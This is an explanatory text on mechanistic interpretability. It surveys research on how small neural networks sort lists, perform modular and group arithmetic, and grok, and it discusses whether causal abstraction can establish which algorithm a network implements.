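A network may not need a full trace. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) alternated between training a two-layer transformer to sort and training it on a simpler task. Given a list and one of its numbers, the transformer had to output that number's successor, the next number in sorted order. For the list 8, 3, 5 and the number 3, the answer is 5.

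The training lists had at most 20 numbers between 1 and 100, and most had five or fewer. Without the extra successor task, accuracy on lists of 100 numbers stayed below 1 per cent, even with 160 million training examples or a network of 12 layers. With the task, accuracy rose to 52.4 per cent. It reached 92.6 per cent when the researchers also included many repeated numbers in a tenth of the training lists. Training on the same lists without the successor task left accuracy close to zero.

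Other plausible extra tasks worked less well. Completing a row of identical numbers helped only slightly, and identifying the rarer of two numbers made sorting worse than training with no extra task. Awasthi and Gupta conclude that an extra task helps most if it matches the method the network already tends to use. Their conclusion agrees with what other researchers found inside small sorting transformers, since finding the successor is one step of next-larger lookup. Ordinary sorting also includes this step, but the network's input then contains everything it has written so far. The successor task gives it only the one number, which may keep it from relying on the length of the earlier output.

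### What exact learning guarantees

High accuracy on long lists does not guarantee that a network will sort every list correctly. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove that networks can emulate any given circuit of elementary operations to a chosen accuracy, but they do not prove that training will find the right parameters. Researchers studying exact learning try to prove that as well.

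Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer. The result of training can be calculated in the limit where that layer is infinitely wide. For any input, the outputs of networks trained from different random starting values then follow a normal distribution with a known mean. The average output of enough networks comes close to this mean, and rounding it to 0 or 1 after each step removes the remaining error.

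Each training example is a single rule, such as how to add two bits or pass on a carry, rather than a solved problem. Forty such examples are enough for adding 10-bit numbers. A large enough collection of infinitely wide networks is guaranteed to have a high probability of carrying out the procedure exactly, but this guarantee does not extend to a single network of ordinary size.

One of Back de Luca and colleagues' tasks is executing an instruction that subtracts and then jumps to another step if the result is negative. They do not study sorting, but any program can be built from this instruction, including one that sorts. The sorting method would then come from the program, not from training.

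Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent networks that read one cell of a grid, write a symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. The traces record only these actions and omit the subprogram calls that Reed and de Freitas provided. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, some networks passed every test with 5,000-digit numbers.

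Training on correct steps does not by itself determine which algorithm a network learns. Papazov and colleagues built a machine that reproduces every correct trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs must be to show that two such machines always agree.

The researchers therefore extracted a discrete machine from each of several trained networks, for instance by grouping nearby internal states and treating each group as one state. These machines are small enough to analyse completely. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that the machines add, multiply or simulate any program correctly for inputs of every length, and the researchers verified the proofs. The tasks did not include sorting.

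The proofs cover the extracted machines, and they apply to the original networks only if the networks' internal states keep matching the machines' states, however long the computation runs. In one test, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports this assumption but cannot establish it for all inputs. Cai and colleagues did not need this assumption for their sorting networks, because frequent memory resets left them a finite number of cases to check.

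## Modular addition and disputes over which algorithm was found

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by 12 and keeping the remainder. Small networks can learn this kind of addition for any modulus. Several groups of researchers have worked out from the weights how the networks do it, but the groups disagree about what they found.

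### Adding by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 12,769 such sums, so a lookup table would be small, and Bayless's size argument for long lists doesn't apply. But the network was trained on 30 per cent of the sums and eventually got nearly all the others right, which a table of the training sums could not do.

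According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers on a circle. Each number lies an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ further round than the last, where $P$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, and a full turn around the circle brings the total back to the start, as on a clock. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles. If $x$ is the angle of $a$ and $y$ the angle of $b$, it combines them by the standard identities

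$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that adds up waves of several frequencies, with weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Every wave reaches its maximum at the right answer, where $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of $P$.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With $k = 1$, each step is 51.4°, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90 and their sines −0.97 and −0.43, so the first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. That is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle of 2. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are:

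| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With a large modulus, a single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. Modulo 113, the wave with frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8. But the wave with frequency 35 gives that answer −0.99, so adding the two waves puts its score far below that of the right answer.

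### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the vectors for the numbers, only six of 56 possible frequencies stood out. Later parts of the network relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The score formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

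They also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. In another test, they deleted from the feed-forward neurons' output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

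These results are strong evidence that the network uses waves to add, but weaker evidence about how it combines the waves for $a$ and $b$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a few shared waves can represent the whole addition table, but that a network need not implement the formula literally.

### Grokking

The network learned its training sums early, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

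Because they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's loss using only the five frequencies, and its loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it still answered those sums correctly but shifted from memory to calculation, relying increasingly on the frequencies while its accuracy hardly changed. The jump came after that, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

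Weight decay seems to drive the change, because it penalises large weights and the general method works with smaller weights than memorising does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. Barez and colleagues report that an account based on competition between the two solutions also predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and in "semi-grokking", the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy.

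### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and described a second one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention weights, which limited the attention layer to adding the vectors for the two numbers. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines, and Zhong and colleagues thought ordinary attention did this. But the networks with constant attention also learned to add perfectly.

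The Pizza method starts from the same circle but uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. The network has to find which line the midpoint is on, much as one might find which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. It can ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on by using absolute values, which are easy to build because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

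For a single frequency, the two methods give these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$
$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, it is 0.90. For 1 + 5, it is only 0.22 because the numbers lie almost opposite each other, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. The problem is worse on an ordinary clock face, where 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums but both midpoints are exactly at the centre.

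Additional frequencies help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close on another. With $k=2$, the factor for 1 + 5 rises to 0.90. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

Their main test for telling the methods apart uses the extra factor. They take the score of the right answer for every pair and calculate

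$$q = \frac{\text{average spread among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread among all pairs}},$$

where spread means standard deviation. A low value means that the score depends mostly on the distance between the two numbers, as in the Pizza. Their example with constant attention had a value of 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. A second test compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The two responses were 99 per cent alike in the first network and 33 per cent alike in the second.

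A formula's fit to the scores is a less reliable guide. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, and that the Pizza formula fits artificial Clock scores equally well.

Zhong and colleagues also varied attention gradually from constant to ordinary. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of all their one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

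### The case for a single algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They looked at what each feed-forward neuron receives before its ReLU. In nearly all neurons this is close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$:

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R).$$

They proved that the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine the shape that neurons of the same frequency jointly represent. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, and the pairs fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock requires all pairs with the same sum to fall on a single point of a circle at this stage, but this happens in neither case.

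Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded two trained networks, a Pizza and a Clock, that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both contained the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The team also trained hundreds more networks and found that neurons in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two numbers through separate weights, which learn the torus.

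The disc in a published Clock network is good evidence that attention does not do all of the multiplication. But the evidence better supports calling the two kinds of transformer "nearly the same", as a heading in the paper does, than "the same". With ordinary attention, some neurons also receive a wave in $a+b$, so attention does a little of the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also rated the difference between the two kinds as very strong when they applied Zhong and colleagues' second test. They reply that the tests only detect how far the two shifts differ. This would explain why the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which receive the two numbers through separate weights, score between 0.976 and 0.990 on the first test. A high score does not by itself show that a network multiplies as the Clock does.

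The groups disagree partly because they examined different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in the final scores, because different internal circuits can produce that pattern. Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the neurons' output, after the ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found separate waves in the neurons' input. These findings can both be true, since a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves also creates products of them.

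Three papers from 2026 are consistent with this account. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that if each ReLU neuron in a network adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, with random shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, the network's probability of giving the right sum approaches 1 as neurons are added. The output weights are also waves, shifted by $\phi_L + \phi_R$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same relation between input and output shifts in trained networks, where each neuron keeps a single frequency. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* studies image-generating networks that add pictured numbers, and finds the separate waves in the attention layer and their products in the feed-forward layer.

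### A shared template

Seven months before the paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with several of the same members proposed a different way to unify the results. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits differ but described both as versions of one abstract algorithm. They compared the two circuits to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue.

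Their template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a sum modulo 91 into a sum modulo 7 and a sum modulo 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10, the only number below 91 that fits both. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way, but a network can do something similar with overlapping sets. On the circle with frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. If the right answer is 50, a neuron with this frequency may respond to a set such as 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and 50 is the number all the sets share.

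The template predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus $n$, McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer leads every other by more than a share $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number $m$ of random frequencies satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

This gives four frequencies for $n = 113$ and eight for $n = 10{,}000$ if the lead must be a tenth at least half the time. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks also preferred frequencies that divide it exactly.

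The template therefore makes predictions that could have failed. But it leaves out the detail that explains why a Pizza network with one circle fails on numbers that lie opposite each other. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description, even if both are correct.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine rearrangements. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. These rearrangements form a group, as do the integers under addition modulo $n$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to output the result of combining two group elements, and proposed that the networks use a generalised Clock.

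In their account, the network turns each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation. The score of an answer $c$ is a trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal:

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right).$$

The trace of the matrix product is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the Clock's score.

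In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. They could recover the matrix for the combined rearrangement almost exactly from the hidden neurons, and deleting the part that carried the larger of the two matrices destroyed the network's performance. The representations a network learned depended on its random starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which ones it has learned only after training.

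Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron detects whether the result belongs to a set called a coset, such as all rearrangements that move item 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves item 1 to some place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The second moves the item in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for that place. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the result is in the set. If item 1 goes to place 2 but the second rearrangement fills place 5 from place 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, which counts against every answer in the set. There are 25 such sets, one for each combination of item and place, which is enough to identify any rearrangement.

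The ReLU discards negative totals, so the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which responds to both positive and negative totals. Across 128 networks, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account does not predict. They also showed that the number of cosets two rearrangements share correlates with the trace, so scores that look like traces do not prove that the network multiplies matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where the matrices are 1 and −1.

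The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. One can write a rearrangement of five items as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 where an item's row meets the column of its new place and 0 elsewhere. Each of the 25 facts is one entry of this matrix, and the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found is the same matrix with a constant part removed. For cosets of this kind, the two groups largely agree about what the hidden layer computes. They disagree about whether it does so by multiplying matrices or by having numbers cancel, which is a factual question at any level of description.

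### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier groups had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a small, fixed set of vectors, and multiplying by the representation's matrices only rearranges that set. A neuron's input weights fit this description exactly when they fit both earlier ones. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The one learned more often needs at least 25 neurons, and the other needs at least 100.

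Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than this difference. The guarantee itself is of little use for such a small task, because it is easy to try all 14,400 inputs. But an explanation that captures how the network works should give a good guarantee in less time than trying them all.

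For 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five items, checking accuracy by trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average, while a proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, whereas a proof based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. This suggests that the coset explanation leaves much of the computation unexplained, but does not refute it, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

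Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation cannot correctly describe. The results again fit that explanation, which shows that an explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong.

For about half of the networks, the new explanation gave no guarantee either. In many of these, Wu and colleagues then found specific departures from the explanation, such as missing combinations of vectors. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had reported. Both groups had described real features of the weights, but those features did not determine how the network combines them.

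## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Researchers' disagreement about Clock and Pizza networks is partly about what it takes for a network to implement one algorithm rather than another. Philosophers raised the same problem about brains and computers decades ago. One proposed solution, causal abstraction, now guides much of the research on how networks work internally. It is easiest to follow on a task simpler than modular addition.

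The network sees two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the network must answer whether that relation is the same for both pairs. For A, A, B, B the answer is yes, because the objects match within each pair. For A, B, C, D it is also yes, because the objects differ within each pair. For A, B, C, C it is no. Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983 to test abstract thought in animals. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed if they first get some help with symbols, while pigeons have not. Some psychologists argued that neural networks could not learn such tasks in a way that carries over to new objects.

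An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. A system could also get every answer right in other ways, such as storing the first object and doing all the computation in one final step.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that follows the obvious algorithm. Its four inputs $x$ are numbers, with 0 for one kind of object and 1 for another. They pass through two layers of four neurons, $h$ and $g$, to a single output $y$. Written out neuron by neuron, the network's three weight matrices give:

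$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),$$

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),$$

$$g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), \qquad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4),$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4).$$

The answer is yes if $y$ is 0 and no if $y$ is positive. (The paper prints the two weights of −0.99 without their minus signs, which would make the network wrong whenever both pairs differ. The matching formula in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer work on the theory, has the minus signs.)

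The first two neurons in $h$ are both 0 if the first pair is the same, and one of them is positive if it differs. The other two neurons do this for the second pair. If $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the two differences, the rest of the network computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99\,(p+q)\big).$$

This is 0 when both pairs are the same or both differ, and 0.01 when only one pair differs.

To test whether the first two neurons really carry the result of the first comparison, we can copy their values from a run on one input into a run on another:

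| Run | Inputs | $h$ | $g$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Input 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Input 1, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from input 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

We can make the same swap in the algorithm. Both comparisons then have the result "different", the first from input 2 and the second from input 1, so the algorithm also answers yes. Neither input alone gives that answer, so the swap did not simply copy over an answer.

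Such a swap is an interchange intervention. It is the activation patching described earlier, except that the algorithm now predicts what the output should be. An algorithm $H$ is a causal abstraction of a network $N$ if the two agree under every matching intervention $i$:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In the example, $\tau$ maps the first two neurons to "same" if they are equal and to "different" otherwise, and ignores the layer $g$. *Causal Abstraction* has a similar hand-built network for three shapes, with 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to replace one comparison's result with its result from another input, and 531,441 ways to replace both at once. The accompanying code confirms that the network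 and the algorithm always agree.

Trained networks seldom agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which they do. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on a question with two equally common answers. If a network treats one pair of different objects as the same, then strictly speaking it implements a more complicated algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more. We can also call the exception a mistake only if we compare the network with the simpler algorithm.

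### A match that appears only after rotation

A network can follow an algorithm without keeping its intermediate values in separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

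and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. The total is 1.88 for the inputs 1, 1 and at most 1.28 for all others, so the network is always right.

Suppose we take $h_1$ to stand for the first input and copy it from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 1. Both inputs should now count as 1, but the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs no. This fails because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, formed by rotating them by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first value across, and reapply the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs yes. The rotation loses and adds no information, since it only describes the same two values along different axes.

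Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained a network with three layers on the task with two pairs. Random vectors stood for the objects, and the network was right every time, even on objects that were not in its training data. They froze the network and trained only a rotation of its internal values, looking for the one that gave the best match with a given algorithm. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, and a mapping that used eight rotated directions for each intermediate value, the matches were:

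| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares both pairs, after rotation | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Compares only the first pair separately, after rotation | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Stores the first object, after rotation | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Compares both pairs, best search over groups of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |

Without the rotation, the best match for the obvious algorithm was 73 per cent, from the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three attempts and were scored on the same swaps used to train the rotation. But the third row was selected and scored the same way, and it stayed at chance.

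Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the stored comparison was just a record of the objects. They looked for a part of the first comparison's values that carried the first object's identity, and again got a match of about 50 per cent. The network appears to store the relation between the objects and discard their identities.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a Google language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The model's values perfectly matched an algorithm that stores whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But those values could be split into separate records of the two words, with a match of 97 to 98 per cent. BERT therefore stored only the two words, even though the perfect match had suggested that it stored the relation between them.

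In small untrained networks, which perform no better than chance, no rotation improved the match. When the layer had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, a rotation did improve the match, because the search for a rotation had much more random structure to choose from.

### Stones that sort

Before this research, philosophers worried that the computation attributed to a system might be in the mapping instead. According to an early theory, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical system meets this condition, which makes implementation trivial.

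A stone lying in the sun warms from 20.1 to 20.2 and then to 20.3 degrees. If the first temperature stands for the list 8, 3, 5, the second for 3, 8, 5 and the third for 3, 5, 8, the stone has gone through the steps of selection sort in order. Under a different mapping, the same temperatures could stand for moves in a chess game.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more structure. A computation's state usually has several components, such as the three places in a list, and each must correspond to its own part of the system. These parts must also affect one another as the computation specifies, including in situations that never occur. The stone has no part that holds the first number, so there is no way to change that number to 9 and see whether the stone sorts 9, 3, 5 instead.

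Geiger, Harding and Icard present causal abstraction as a precise version of this idea, since interventions test what a system would do in situations that haven't occurred. The hand-built network passes this test and the stone fails it. However, Chalmers's conditions don't settle which mappings from a system's parts to a computation we should allow, and a rotation is only one kind of mapping.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

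Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial again if we allow every reversible mapping. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the neurons produces each possible output.
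4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem cannot show that a chess algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network that sorts. But for a network that sorts by next-larger lookup, the causal abstractions would include selection sort, counting sort and any other sorting method that fits into the network.

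The proof builds a mapping that contains the answers. Suppose we want to show that a network checks whether the first pair matches in the two-pair task, even though it doesn't. Each layer's state identifies the input, so the mapping can look up the input and write "same" or "different" into a new coordinate, while the other coordinates record which input it was. Swapping in "different" for an input whose first pair is the same creates a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The mapping has to turn this combination back into some setting of the neurons, but nothing determines which, so we can choose an unused setting that happens to make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer.

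Like Blockhead, the mapping has a stored answer for every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

They also tested whether small neural networks that can run backwards as well as forwards could learn such mappings in practice. On the task with two pairs, the learned mappings reached near-perfect matches in all three layers of a trained network, whereas rotations did well only in the early layers. On a network with random parameters, the learned mappings still reached a match of more than 80 per cent.

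Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm stores whether the first or the second name is repeated, and outputs the other one. Before any training, when the parameters are random and the models cannot do the task, the match between the algorithm and the models was 100 per cent at every size.

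This goes beyond the theorem, because these models violate its fifth assumption. It also means that a perfect match on swaps is no evidence that a model can do the task, unless we know something about the mapping. Powerful probes have the same problem, since they may compute the quantity themselves instead of finding it in the model.

None of the learned mappings matched the network for two pairs with the algorithm that stores the first object, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger mapping would have. The match was also low when they tested the language models on sentences with names that the mapping had not been trained on.

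### What restricting the mapping achieves

One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the match under rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A more powerful mapping gave an almost perfect match from the start, so only the rotations distinguished the trained model from the untrained one.

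Sutter and colleagues admit that this result makes rotations look like the right choice, but they know of no principle that would justify it. Some networks also store information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction. We will miss algorithms in such networks if we allow only rotations, but if we allow other transformations as well, we may find algorithms that are not there.

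Simple mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later in the model, so it cannot affect any output.

As an invented example, suppose the gender neuron is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the model's value for number is −1 for both. The model writes "is" when the number value is negative and "are" when it is positive. We then replace the man sentence's component along the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number value with the component from the woman sentence. The difference of 6 in gender shifts the number value by half as much, from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". This makes it look as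 if the model uses plural verbs after singular female subjects, which it never does.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a finding a parasite feature. They report parasite features in real language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. This weakens the result for the network with two pairs, though that network's failure to match the algorithm that stores the first object suggests that the rotations could not fit every algorithm.

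Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They accept that, with unrestricted mappings, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They keep this generous definition because even a contrived mapping specifies which changes to a network would make it behave as if a step of the algorithm had changed. But they hold that some true claims of implementation explain little.

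They illustrate this with a circuit for the same task. It compares the first pair, separately works out the final answer from all four objects, and outputs that answer. It never compares the second pair by itself, but we can recover that comparison because the objects in the second pair match exactly when the final answer agrees with the first comparison. For example, if the objects in the first pair differ and the answer is no, those in the second pair must match. With this relabelling, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But to set the first comparison to "same", we would have to rewire the circuit so that it worked out its answer from the second pair only.

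Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same steps should work as soon as one pair consists of arrows. A mapping built from a list of known inputs predicts nothing about arrows. The failure on unfamiliar names in the Pythia experiment is an example, and looking for such failures is a practical way to detect a contrived mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite experiments in which simple mappings helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

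This reply implies that finding a causal abstraction does not by itself tell us how a network works, though many researchers wanted it to. Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect the right restriction on mappings to depend on the kind of system, the kind of task, and what we want to explain. If they are right, we cannot fully answer "which algorithm does this network implement?" until we say which mappings we allow and which new cases the explanation should cover.

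### Several algorithms for one network

Even under a sensible restriction, more than one algorithm may fit a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of a network. A successful interchange test therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one, or that the computation happens in only one place.

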